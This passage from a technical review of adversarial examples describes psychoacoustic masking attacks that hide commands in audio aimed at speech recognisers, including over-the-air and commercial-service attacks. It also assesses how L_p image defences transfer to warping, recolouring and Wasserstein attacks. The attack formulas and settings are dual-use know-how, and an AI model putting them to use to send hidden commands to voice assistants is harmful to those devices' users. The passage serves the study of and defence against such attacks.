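where $\lambda$ is a margin by which the attacker is willing to exceed the threshold. The attack sets negative values to zero, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the gradient by it. It then multiplies the gradient by a second factor, the threshold itself, rescaled in the same way. Schönherr and colleagues added this because the first factor alone didn't always hold the changes down when there was little room.

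If the threshold in one bin is 50 dB, the margin is 20 dB and the change has reached 40 dB, the change has 30 dB of room left. If the most room anywhere in the recording is 75 dB and the least is zero, the first factor is 0.4. The factor falls to zero when the change reaches 70 dB, and the bin then gets no further push. Without the margin, this would happen at 50 dB. Some bins still end up too loud, because a step can overshoot and a change to one bin also affects its neighbours.

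### What the margin costs and buys

The table shows results after 500 steps, with one target text for all the recordings. The word error rate (WER) is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the target text, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. The noise figures are the average amount by which the noise exceeds the masking threshold, with bins below the threshold counted as zero.

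| Margin above the threshold | WER, speech | Excess noise, speech | Excess noise, music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB | 3.92 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 3.56 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB | 3.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

A WER can exceed 100% because the recogniser may output many words that aren't in the target. The attack aims to keep the perturbation below the masking threshold but doesn't fully achieve this. Even with no margin, the average excess is about 3 dB. The margins that work well are large, and at 20 dB the perturbation may have ten times the sound pressure that the masking model allows.

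At a margin of 20 dB, forced alignment improved both measures, reducing the WER from 64.29% to 36.43% and the excess noise from 7.04 to 5.49 dB. Running the attack for longer (1,000 steps) at a margin of 30 dB reduced the WER from 16.43% to 7.50% but increased the excess noise from 5.88 to 6.85 dB.

The attack did much better in a second experiment. Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and target texts at random, leaving out targets that were too long for the recording, and checked the transcript every 100 steps until it was exactly right. Out of 100 attempts in each setting, the number of failures after 5,000 steps ranged from two (speech with a 40 dB margin) to nine (music with no margin). So the strict setting can work, although it may take 500 or 1,000 steps. The table's single target text may have been too long for some recordings, since the WER rose with the number of speech sounds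 per second that the attack had to hide.

For a ten-second recording, 500 steps took less than two minutes on a six-core desktop processor. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech took about an hour on a graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they ran ten at once.

### Understanding the words and hearing the noise

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed chamber. In the first, 22 people transcribed nine original and nine attacked recordings. None were native English speakers, and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, so they made a fair number of mistakes. But their error rates were almost the same, at 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacked versions. Nobody picked up the hidden sentences. When listeners heard the added noise by itself, none recognised any speech in it.

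The noise itself was still audible. In the second test, 27 listeners rated different versions of nine recordings from 0 to 100 against the original. Versions made with masking thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without, but listeners usually rated the original higher still. For a recording of birdsong, however, many ratings of the attacked versions were above 80 and close to the original's. A margin of 0 dB scored slightly better than 20 or 40 dB, though only the difference between 0 and 40 was significant. Schönherr and colleagues suggest that the improvement was so small because a 0 dB margin needs more steps, and each step can add noise.

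This comparison was a stricter test than a real attack would be, because a victim doesn't have the original to compare. The transcription test is too lenient, because people can understand a sentence through a lot of hiss.

### First fool the recogniser, then hide the change

Qin and colleagues put the masking threshold into the loss instead of using it to scale the gradient. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that converts a spectrum to text with a single network. They found it difficult to minimise the recognition loss and a masking penalty together from the start, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold without losing its effect, so they split the attack into two stages.

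The first stage resembles the attack of Carlini and Wagner. It ignores masking and looks for a perturbation that works within an L_infinity bound $\epsilon$:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(\delta-\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\ell_{net}$ is the recogniser's loss for the target sentence $y$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The bound starts large and shrinks as the attack succeeds. The second stage starts from the result, drops the bound and minimises

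$$\ell_{net}(f(x+\delta),y)+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k}\max\big\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big\}$$

where $K$ is the number of frequency bins, $\bar p_\delta$ the level of the perturbation and $\theta_x$ the masking threshold of the original recording. If the threshold in a bin is 30 dB, a perturbation of 35 dB costs 5 and anything up to 30 dB costs nothing. The attack can therefore make the perturbation much louder under a loud vowel while taking it out of the pauses.

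The weight $\alpha$ starts at a small value, such as 0.05. Every 20 steps, the attack raises $\alpha$ if the transcript matches the target, and every 50 steps it lowers $\alpha$ if the transcript doesn't match. The attack therefore alternates between fooling the recogniser and hiding the change, much as the colour attack PerC-AL does for images. The penalty discourages energy above the threshold but doesn't rule it out.

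Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The target for each recording was a different sentence of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 attacked recordings exactly as their targets, but it got only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings exactly right.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, excluded three who failed check questions, and gave each person one of three tests. The participants wore headphones and could replay every recording. For comparison, the researchers also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same recordings with the same target sentences, and it too succeeded every time.

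| Answer | Untouched recording | Attack with masking | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the attacked version | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Judged the recording identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Both attacks always succeeded on the same material, so the large difference between the last two columns is good evidence that masking hides a perturbation better than an L_infinity bound does. In direct comparisons, participants judged the masked version more natural 83% of the time.

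The evidence that nobody can hear the masked version is weaker. In the first test, the difference between 19% and 23% wasn't statistically significant, but only about 25 people took each test, and a test that small can easily miss a difference of several points. In the other two tests, people could tell some of the masked versions from the originals. They also improved with practice, by about three percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The first test is the most realistic for a victim who hears one recording once.

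This attack may be slow. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) estimates that this attack and earlier ones take several hours per example. But that paper proposes a competing attack, and its estimate is much higher than the one hour Carlini and Wagner reported for theirs.

### A weighted penalty, scored by a formula

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, use a smoother penalty. They multiply the perturbation's energy at each frequency $f$ in frame $n$ by the weight

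$$w_n(f)=10^{-\beta\,t_n(f)}$$

where $t_n(f)$ is the masking threshold in decibels and $\beta=0.06$. If the threshold rises by 10 dB, the same energy costs a quarter as much. Unlike the penalty of Qin and colleagues, this one also charges for energy below the threshold, so the attack always has a reason to make the perturbation quieter. The total loss is

$$\alpha\,L(x+\delta,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{percep}(\delta)$$

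with an additional L_2 bound on $\delta$. Here $L$ is the recognition loss and $L_{percep}$ the weighted energy. The weights depend only on the original recording, so the attack can compute them once, convert them into a matrix that acts directly on the samples, and never return to the frequency domain. Szurley and Kolter say that this avoids the numerical instability of the two earlier masking attacks.

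They made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 LibriSpeech recordings as "open the door". All the attacks succeeded, both without the penalty ($\alpha=1$) and with it ($\alpha=0.8$). The penalty made the perturbation louder, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but it raised the PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0. PESQ is a formula that predicts how people would rate speech quality on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5. The score was almost at its maximum at $\alpha=0.4$, but the attack began to fail at $\alpha=0.3$.

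Masking should produce a louder perturbation with a better quality score. But Szurley and Kolter used PESQ instead of human listeners, so their claim that the attacks are virtually imperceptible depends entirely on that formula. PESQ was designed to rate distortions from telephone networks and codecs, which are not optimised to mislead a recogniser. The target is also only three words long, which is much easier to hide than the full sentences used by Qin and colleagues.

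### What a room does to the sound

In all the results so far, the recogniser received the sound file directly. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the file and a microphone records it. The microphone picks up the direct sound first and then a series of echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. A room impulse response $h$ lists the strength of each arrival by its delay, and the recorded sound is

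$$x_h(n)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}h(m)\,x(n-m)$$

where $M$ is the length of the response in samples.

Suppose a wall returns half of the sound pressure after 10 milliseconds. At 100 Hz, the echo is exactly one cycle late, so it adds to the direct sound and makes it 1.5 times as strong. At 150 Hz, it is one and a half cycles late and cancels half of the direct sound. Moving the microphone changes the delay, and therefore which frequencies are strengthened or weakened. A real room has thousands of echoes, which engineers summarise by the reverberation time, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB.

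An attacker who doesn't know the room can train the perturbation on many simulated ones:

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal H}\big[P\big(y\mid(x+\delta)*h\big)\big]$$

where $*$ stands for the sum above and $\mathcal H$ is a distribution over rooms. In practice, the attack draws a new room every step or every few steps and follows the gradient for that room. The idea comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle.

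Qin and colleagues trained on 1,000 simulated rooms and tested 100 recordings in 100 others. They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one random room, then relaxed the L_infinity bound and required success in several rooms at once. Finally, they added the masking penalty.

| Recording | Transcribed as intended in simulated rooms | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Attack without room training | 0% | Not reported |
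| Attack with room training | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Attack with room training and masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

For unmodified recordings, the intended text is what the speaker said. The second row covers Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack from the previous experiments. Neither succeeded at all in the room tests.

When trained on simulated rooms, the masked attack works about half the time, but listeners could hear it. Participants reported noise in 83% of the masked versions, all of the unmasked ones and 6% of the originals. They judged the masked versions different from the originals 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the unmasked ones. These figures aren't fully comparable with those from the earlier listening tests. The originals drew far fewer reports of noise this time, probably because they sounded clean next to the obviously noisy recordings. Even so, 83% is far above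 the 23% in the earlier tests. Qin and colleagues also say their attacks do not fully work in real rooms.

### Real loudspeakers and microphones

Szurley and Kolter used a loudspeaker, but in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb nearly all echoes. With one loudspeaker, the recogniser still made several word errors on average. When one loudspeaker played the original speech and a second played the perturbation, DeepSpeech produced exactly the target text in three out of four trials if it had a language model to correct its spelling. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) object that such a chamber removes the echoes that make over-the-air attacks difficult, so using one is in effect the same as feeding the file to the recogniser.

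*IMPERIO* extends the 2018 attack on Kaldi to audio played in ordinary rooms. It simulates box-shaped rooms up to 15 metres long and wide, with random positions for the loudspeaker and microphone and reverberation times of up to one second. The attack adds the simulated room as a layer in front of the network and draws a new room every ten steps, for up to 2,000 steps.

The team made 20 attacked speech recordings for each setting and played each one five times, except those too distorted to play. The microphone was about three metres from the loudspeaker in a laboratory with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds. A recording counts as a success if Kaldi transcribed it without error, apparently in at least one of the five plays. The signal-to-noise ratio is an average over short segments, and a lower value means more noise.

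| Length of simulated room response | Without masking: WER, successes | Signal-to-noise ratio | With masking: WER, successes | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 samples | 42.2%, 5 of 20 | 7.6 dB | 70.0%, 0 of 20 | 11.5 dB |
| 1,024 samples | 34.9%, 5 of 20 | 7.7 dB | 62.7%, 0 of 20 | 10.4 dB |
| 8,192 samples | 33.3%, 2 of 20 | 3.2 dB | 69.6%, 2 of 20 | 5.5 dB |

With masking, the attack succeeded only twice, both times with the longest simulated responses. Schönherr and colleagues argue that this is enough, because an attacker can prepare a batch of recordings, test them and use the best. That is reasonable if the attacker has time, since a ten-second recording takes about 80 minutes to compute with the shortest response and about four times as long with the longest.

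Those two successes were also noisy. At a ratio of 5.5 dB, the perturbation has roughly half the sound pressure of the speech. The ratio includes noise that the speech masks, so it overstates what people would hear, but the team ran no formal listening test to measure by how much. They say the noise that remains audible is unstructured, so listeners can't make out the hidden command. The 2018 tests showed that this is a much weaker property than being inaudible.

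Longer reverberation made the attack harder. At a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds, the WER without masking rose to 91.6% for the shortest simulated response and 68.7% for the longest. With the longest response, one or two recordings out of 20 succeeded in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the microphone. When furniture blocked the path, none worked in the lecture room or the meeting room. One worked in the office with the loudspeaker outside an open door.

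*IMPERIO* also compares an attack trained on generic rooms with one tailored to the target room, and the results support the conclusion that an attacker gains little from measuring the room in advance. Each version succeeded six times across speech, music and birdsong. The paper reports that the generic version is better, and for speech it had a WER of 42.2% and five successes, against 65.0% and two for the tailored version. But the tailored version had more successes for music and birdsong.

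An earlier over-the-air attack without masking, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), was more reliable but used target phrases of only two or three words. Its listening test had 25 participants for each of six recordings. They heard the recording three times, were told that it contained a hidden phrase, and tried to pick the phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, when guessing would give about three. The paper concludes that the attacks sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable. The test supports the first claim but doesn't show that the attacks are hard to notice, because people can notice noise without finding words in it. Qin and colleagues point out that in one case this attack's perturbation was louder than the original sound.

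### Why robustness makes a perturbation audible

When the recogniser receives a file directly, the perturbation only has to be just strong enough to change the transcript to the target. It can depend on the exact size and timing of thousands of tiny changes. An echo alters all of them, and differently in each room, so a robust perturbation needs enough extra strength to work in every room. Carlini and Wagner saw the same effect with simpler disturbances. Their perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive random noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression.

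The masking threshold depends only on the original recording, so it doesn't rise with this extra strength, and the attack has to give up some robustness or some inaudibility. In the simulated rooms of Qin and colleagues, the masking penalty reduced success from 62.96% to 49.65%, and 19% of the robust recordings couldn't be made less audible without losing robustness. In *IMPERIO*, masking removed every success for the two shorter simulated responses.

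Background noise probably adds to the problem. In a pause, the masking model limits a perturbation to the threshold in quiet, which is a few decibels at the frequencies that matter most for speech. Even Szurley and Kolter's anechoic chamber had a background level of 36 dB, weighted for human hearing, and living rooms and offices are usually noisier. Anything the attacker hides in the pauses is therefore likely to be lost in the noise before it reaches the recogniser, so the attack has to rely on the rest of the perturbation.

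Echoes disrupt the masking less. A room strengthens or weakens each frequency of the speech and of the perturbation by about the same factor, so their difference in decibels hardly changes. Qin and colleagues use this to justify computing the threshold from the original recording instead of recomputing it for every simulated room. The approximation holds as long as most of the echo's energy arrives within one analysis frame.

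### Fitting the music to the command

If the masking threshold is too low to hide a perturbation, an attacker can choose different audio to mask it. The 2018 listening tests suggested this, since attacks were easier to conceal in music and birdsong than in speech. Xu and colleagues take the idea furthest by making the attack sound first and then searching for music to cover it.

The attacker starts from silence and generates a sound that their own copy of Kaldi transcribes as a short Chinese command, such as "play music" or "restart". Adding random noise during the optimisation makes the sound more robust. Because the sound contains the main acoustic features of the command, it also works on recognisers that the attacker has never queried. The attacker then searches over musical notes, instruments, durations and positions, and keeps a combination if its masking threshold fits the sound better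 than before and the recogniser still outputs the command.

Xu and colleagues tested the sounds on commercial speech services from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu. They also played the sounds in a bedroom from a small Bluetooth speaker to a phone about 15 centimetres away.

| Setting | Without music | With masking music |
|---|---|---|
| File sent directly to the service | 81.57% | 69.27% |
| Played and recorded in the bedroom | 74.95% | 60.64% |

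The percentages are averages over the three services. They look far better than those for *IMPERIO*, but they measure something easier, the share of Chinese characters that matched the target, so a two-character command with one wrong character still scores 50%. Xu and colleagues say that getting the exact command on real devices often took several plays. The commands are also only two to four words long, and the phone was twenty times closer than the microphone in the *IMPERIO* laboratory. However, Xu and colleagues attacked commercial systems without access to their internals, which none of the other masking attacks here attempted.

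Ten volunteers listened to the sounds twice through headphones and could adjust the volume. Without music, none recognised the command on the first listen and three did on the second. With music, nobody recognised it on either listen, although a few sensed that the recording contained some information.

This attack uses plainly audible music, so it isn't meant to leave a recording sounding unchanged. The search minimises the average absolute difference between two threshold curves, which treats an excess and a shortfall alike, so it doesn't require the command to stay below the masking threshold. Xu and colleagues concede that listeners gradually notice the hidden information as they replay a recording, and that researchers used to such attacks can identify it fairly easily.

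## Image defences designed for L_p budgets under the other attacks

A defence built for L_p attacks has no guarantee outside its L_p ball, the set of images within the budget. Warps and Wasserstein attacks can easily produce images outside that ball, since both can turn a dark pixel bright. Some robustness may still carry over, because a network trained to resist one kind of faint change may also resist others. In published tests, the amount that carries over ranges from most of it to almost none, depending on the new attack and the norm used in training.

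### A certified network under a Wasserstein attack

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* reports the most optimistic result, from a comparison of three CIFAR-10 networks at a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. One of the networks, taken from an earlier project, has a certified defence against L_infinity changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at radius 0.1 |
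|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified for L_infinity 2/255 | 66.3% | 61% |
| Adversarially trained against the Wasserstein attack | 80.7% | 76% |

The certified network lost only about five points, and the paper calls the transfer remarkable. The certificate explains almost none of it. Any brightness that moves travels at least one pixel, so an attack can change a single value by at most its transport budget, which is the radius times the image's total brightness. A plain mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a total brightness of 1,536 over its three colours. For such an image, this argument keeps every change within 2/255 only if the radius is at most about 0.000005, and the test radius is about 20,000 times larger.

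A better explanation is that projected Sinkhorn, the attack behind these figures, is weak. It wastes much of its budget, and the exact attack by Wu and colleagues cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to about the same 3% accuracy at a twentieth of the radius. A network can therefore look robust under projected Sinkhorn but still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

The certified network resisted an attack that defeated the ordinary one, so the difference between them is real. But the attack probably favours a network built for L_infinity. It steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, as L_infinity attacks do, and its smoothing spreads the change thinly. In the paper's ten CIFAR-10 examples, the largest change to any pixel, summed over the three colours, was 0.165, or about 14 levels out of 255 per colour if all three changed equally. Moving all the brightness of one mid-grey pixel to its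 neighbour changes both by about 127 levels. Exact Wasserstein attacks make sparse changes like this, and the experiment gives little evidence about how well the network resists them.

The certified network is also a smaller ResNet, with four residual blocks of 16 to 64 filters, and it misclassifies a third of the clean images. Under attack, it still classified 92% of the remaining images correctly, but those are presumably the easier ones. The paper reports no attack on an undefended network of the same small design, so the effect of certified training can't be separated from that of size.

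On MNIST, the same paper attacked a network certified for L_infinity changes of up to 0.1, which had a clean accuracy of 98.2%. The attack needed a much larger radius than on the ordinary network to cause the same error rate. The paper reports this result only as a curve, in which accuracy reaches zero before the maximum radius of 2.

Binarisation, a popular MNIST defence that rounds every pixel to black or white, helped only marginally against the Wasserstein attack. It works well against an L_infinity budget of 0.3, because a black pixel raised to 0.3 is rounded back to black. A Wasserstein attack can move more than half of a white pixel's brightness to other pixels, and rounding then turns the white pixel fully black.

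Neither paper that introduced the stronger attacks of 2020 reports an accuracy for an L_p defence, so they don't show how much of this robustness is genuine. Wu and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and networks trained against Wasserstein attacks. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* shows a single ImageNet photograph that fools an L_2-robust network, which doesn't establish how often such failures occur. The figure of 61% is therefore only an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower.

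### Warps, recolourings and LPIPS-bounded attacks

The evidence is much fuller for perceptual attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in six ways. The L_infinity and L_2 attacks used AutoAttack with budgets of 8/255 and 1. StAdv, which warps images, and ReColorAdv, which recolours them, kept the bounds from their original papers. The two perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA, had an LPIPS bound of 0.5, measured with AlexNet. TRADES, in the third row, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

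| Training | Clean | L_infinity | L_2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L_infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| L_infinity, TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| L_2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

All three L_p-trained networks were more accurate under the recolouring attack ReColorAdv than under the attack they had trained on. Their accuracy fell below 10% under warping and to almost zero under LPA.

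The second experiment used ImageNet-100 and the medium bounds from the Mechanical Turk study (4/255 for L_infinity and 4.7 for L_2). Each column is a network and each row an attack. The network in the last column had perceptual adversarial training, which trains on attacked images within an LPIPS bound.

| Attack | Ordinary training | L_infinity training | L_2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
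| None | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| L_infinity | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| L_2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| StAdv | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| ReColorAdv | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| PPGD | 0.0 | 1.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| LPA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The training norm matters a great deal here. The L_2-trained network kept 56.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 22.0% under PPGD, while the L_infinity-trained one kept 10.8% and 1.5%. The L_infinity-trained network did better only against recolouring.

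L_p defences did very badly under LPA, but so did the perceptually trained network, which fell to 2.4% accuracy, so LPA is a poor measure of transfer. PPGD is more informative. On ImageNet-100, the L_2-trained network was only seven points behind the perceptually trained one under PPGD.

### Surviving all five attacks at once

An attacker who can choose among several attacks needs only one to work. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also measured the share of ImageNet-100 images that a network classified correctly under all five attacks (L_infinity, L_2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv). This share was 0.5% with L_infinity training, 12.3% with L_2 training and 32.5% with perceptual training.

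A network's union accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under the worst single attack, and it falls below that when different attacks break different images. The L_2-trained network classified 22.8% of images correctly under its worst attack, StAdv, but only about half of those images also survived the other four attacks. The perceptually trained network did better on both measures, with 37.7% accuracy under its worst attack and 86% of those images surviving the other four.

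Laidlaw and colleagues also report a mean accuracy against attacks a network had not trained on, of 31.5% for L_2 training and 46.4% for perceptual training. These two means cover different attacks. The first matches the table only if it includes LPA, where nearly every network scores zero, and the second only if it excludes LPA. On the four attacks that were new to both networks (L_infinity, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv), the means are 39.2% and 48.6%. This reduces the advantage of perceptual training from fifteen points to nine, most of which come from the warping attack, StAdv.

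Training against attacks outside the L_p family also transfers poorly. On the same dataset, a network trained against StAdv kept 2.6% accuracy under the L_infinity attack and 2.9% under ReColorAdv. One trained against ReColorAdv kept 0.2% under the L_infinity attack and 0% under StAdv. Of the five single attacks, L_2 was clearly the best to train against for a defender who didn't know which attack to expect.

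### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had already reached much the same conclusion with a different set of attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, lets a defender train on L_infinity or L_2 attacks and then tests the network on six others:

- L_1, with the Frank-Wolfe method in place of projection
- Elastic, a smoothed version of StAdv's warping
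- JPEG, which changes the frequency components that JPEG files store
- Fog, which optimises the settings of a fog-rendering algorithm
- Snow, which optimises the brightness and direction of simulated snowflakes
- Gabor, which covers the image with striped noise and optimises properties such as its orientation

Random fog or snow hardly affects a classifier. The optimised versions cause confident errors, and the optimised snowflakes are fainter than the random ones.

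Raw accuracies would be hard to compare across such different attacks, so Kang and colleagues divide by what adversarial training can achieve. For an attack $A$ and a model $M$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy at each of six distortion sizes, and ATA is the best accuracy that any network trained against $A$ itself reaches at that size. If a model averages 30% over the six sizes and the purpose-trained networks average 60%, its score is 50. The benchmark's headline figure, mUAR, is the mean over the six attacks.

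The team trained 48 networks. The table shows some of those trained on L_p attacks, with L_2 budgets converted to a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score under L_infinity | Score under L_2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L_infinity 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L_infinity 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L_infinity 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
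| L_2 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L_2 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L_2 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

L_p training triples the ordinary network's mUAR, but the best L_p-trained network still has about half the robustness that training against each specific attack would give. One of the six attacks is an L_p attack, so the figure for the other five may be lower.

As the L_infinity training budget grows from 4/255 to 32/255, the score under L_infinity attack rises from 72.1 to 88.1, but mUAR falls from 42.3 to 31.8. A larger budget can therefore improve a network's score on the standard L_infinity benchmark while making it less robust, on average, to the other attacks. With L_2 training, mUAR levels off as the budget grows.

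All the networks in these two studies are several years old. The L_infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network in the first table kept 49.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% in 2024. Neither study tested a network that strong, or diffusion purification, which adds noise to an input and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The falling mUAR scores are a reason not to assume that greater robustness inside the L_infinity ball brings greater robustness outside it, though it may.

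### When to expect transfer

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained networks against each single attack, so the same kind of ratio can be calculated from their results. The next table gives the accuracy gain over an ordinary network from L_p training as a share of the gain from training against the attack itself.

| Dataset and new attack | L_infinity training | L_2 training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, recolouring | 84% | 82% |
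| CIFAR-10, warping | 9% | 14% |
| ImageNet-100, recolouring | 52% | 43% |
| ImageNet-100, JPEG | 14% | 76% |
| ImageNet-100, warping | 7% | 35% |

Most of this pattern makes sense if robustness carries over when the new attack's changes mostly fit inside the trained ball, or nearly do. The two L_p attacks are the clearest example. On ImageNet-100, changing every entry by 4/255 gives an L_2 length of 6.1, not far beyond the L_2 budget of 4.7. An L_2-trained network is therefore trained on similar changes, and it kept 46.1% accuracy under the L_infinity attack. But an L_2 budget of 4.7 is enough to turn 22 entries from black to white, which is far outside the L_infinity ball, and the L_infinity-trained network kept 3.7% accuracy under the L_2 attack. This explanation assumes that the training budgets were close to the test budgets.

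Recolouring shifts many pixels by a modest amount, so it resembles an L_infinity change. If ReColorAdv's bound of 0.06 applied directly to RGB values, it would be about 15/255. That is about twice the L_infinity budget on CIFAR-10 and four times the budget on ImageNet-100, which would explain why transfer is weaker on ImageNet-100. Warping, by contrast, makes large changes along edges, most of which exceed an L_infinity budget.

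The JPEG result probably has a similar cause. The transform that JPEG uses to turn blocks of pixels into frequencies roughly preserves L_2 length but not the size of the largest entry, so small changes across many frequencies can add up to a large change at a single pixel.

A Wasserstein budget allows some changes that fit within the usual L_p budgets and others that far exceed them. On the same plain mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, an attacker with a radius of 0.005 could add a faint checkerboard, lowering half of the values by 0.005 and raising their neighbours by as much. Each value then changes by 1.3 levels out of 255, well within a certificate for 2/255. The attacker could instead move all the brightness from 15 values to their neighbours. This changes 30 entries by half the brightness range and has an L_2 length of 2.7, which is outside every L_p budget in common use on this dataset. An L_p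 defence may stop the first attack but not the second, so a single accuracy "at radius 0.005" depends heavily on which kind the attack algorithm tends to find.

Training on an L_p ball large enough to cover every attack would not work. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the L_p sizes of images from five attacks varied enormously, so the ball would have to be huge, and training on it would ruin the network. The mUAR scores for large L_infinity budgets support this.

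Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, look for transfer inside the network instead of in the image. They consider the logits $h(x)$, the raw class scores, and ask how far each attack can move them. Let $\mathcal L_1$ and $\mathcal L_2$ be the average losses under two attacks, with the first the more damaging, and let $d_1(x)$ and $d_2(x)$ be the furthest that each attack can move the logits of an image $x$, in L_2 distance. Then, with high probability over a sample of $n$ images,

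$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

where $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $n$ grows. Dai and colleagues take this as a reason to penalise the movement of the logits during training, even if the defender knows only one of the attacks.

The theorem supports that less than it seems to. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the loss under the second attack is at least the clean loss. The gap between the two attacks' losses therefore can't exceed what the first attack adds to the clean loss, which the first term in the brackets already limits. If the new attack is the more damaging one, stabilising the logits under the old attack shrinks an unnecessary term in the bound. Whether it also stabilises them under the new attack is an empirical question.

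The penalty seems to give at least some robustness to unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, adding it to L_2 training with a budget of 0.5 significantly improved accuracy under StAdv, which the network had not trained on. Dai and colleagues also report a gain of 5.48 points in union accuracy over L_2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks, but those networks went on to train on the new attacks as they appeared, so the gain doesn't measure transfer. A network trained for L_2 lost some of its L_2 robustness when it then trained only on StAdv.

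### Matching budgets across distances

A radius of 0.1 in one distance and 8/255 in another have no common unit, so an evaluator who can freely choose the second attack's budget can make a defence look as good or as bad as they like. For example, Kang and colleagues found that a network trained on L_2 attacks appeared to defend well against small elastic warps, but testing with larger warps showed that its robustness had not carried over.

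They match attacks by difficulty. For each attack, they start from the largest distortion at which a network trained against the attack is about as accurate under it as an ordinary network is on clean images. They stop where accuracy after such training drops below 25%, or earlier if the images begin to confuse people. Between these limits they double the size at each step, then keep the six sizes whose accuracies after such training are closest to those for L_infinity. For Gabor noise, they chose six sizes out of ten.

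This procedure needs no study with viewers, but it matches attacks by how hard they are for adversarial training rather than by how visible they are. If adversarial training handles an attack badly, the procedure will pick weak versions of it, even if people wouldn't notice much stronger ones. Kang and colleagues accept that their larger distortions are visible because they care about attacks that a defender didn't foresee, whether or not anyone notices them.

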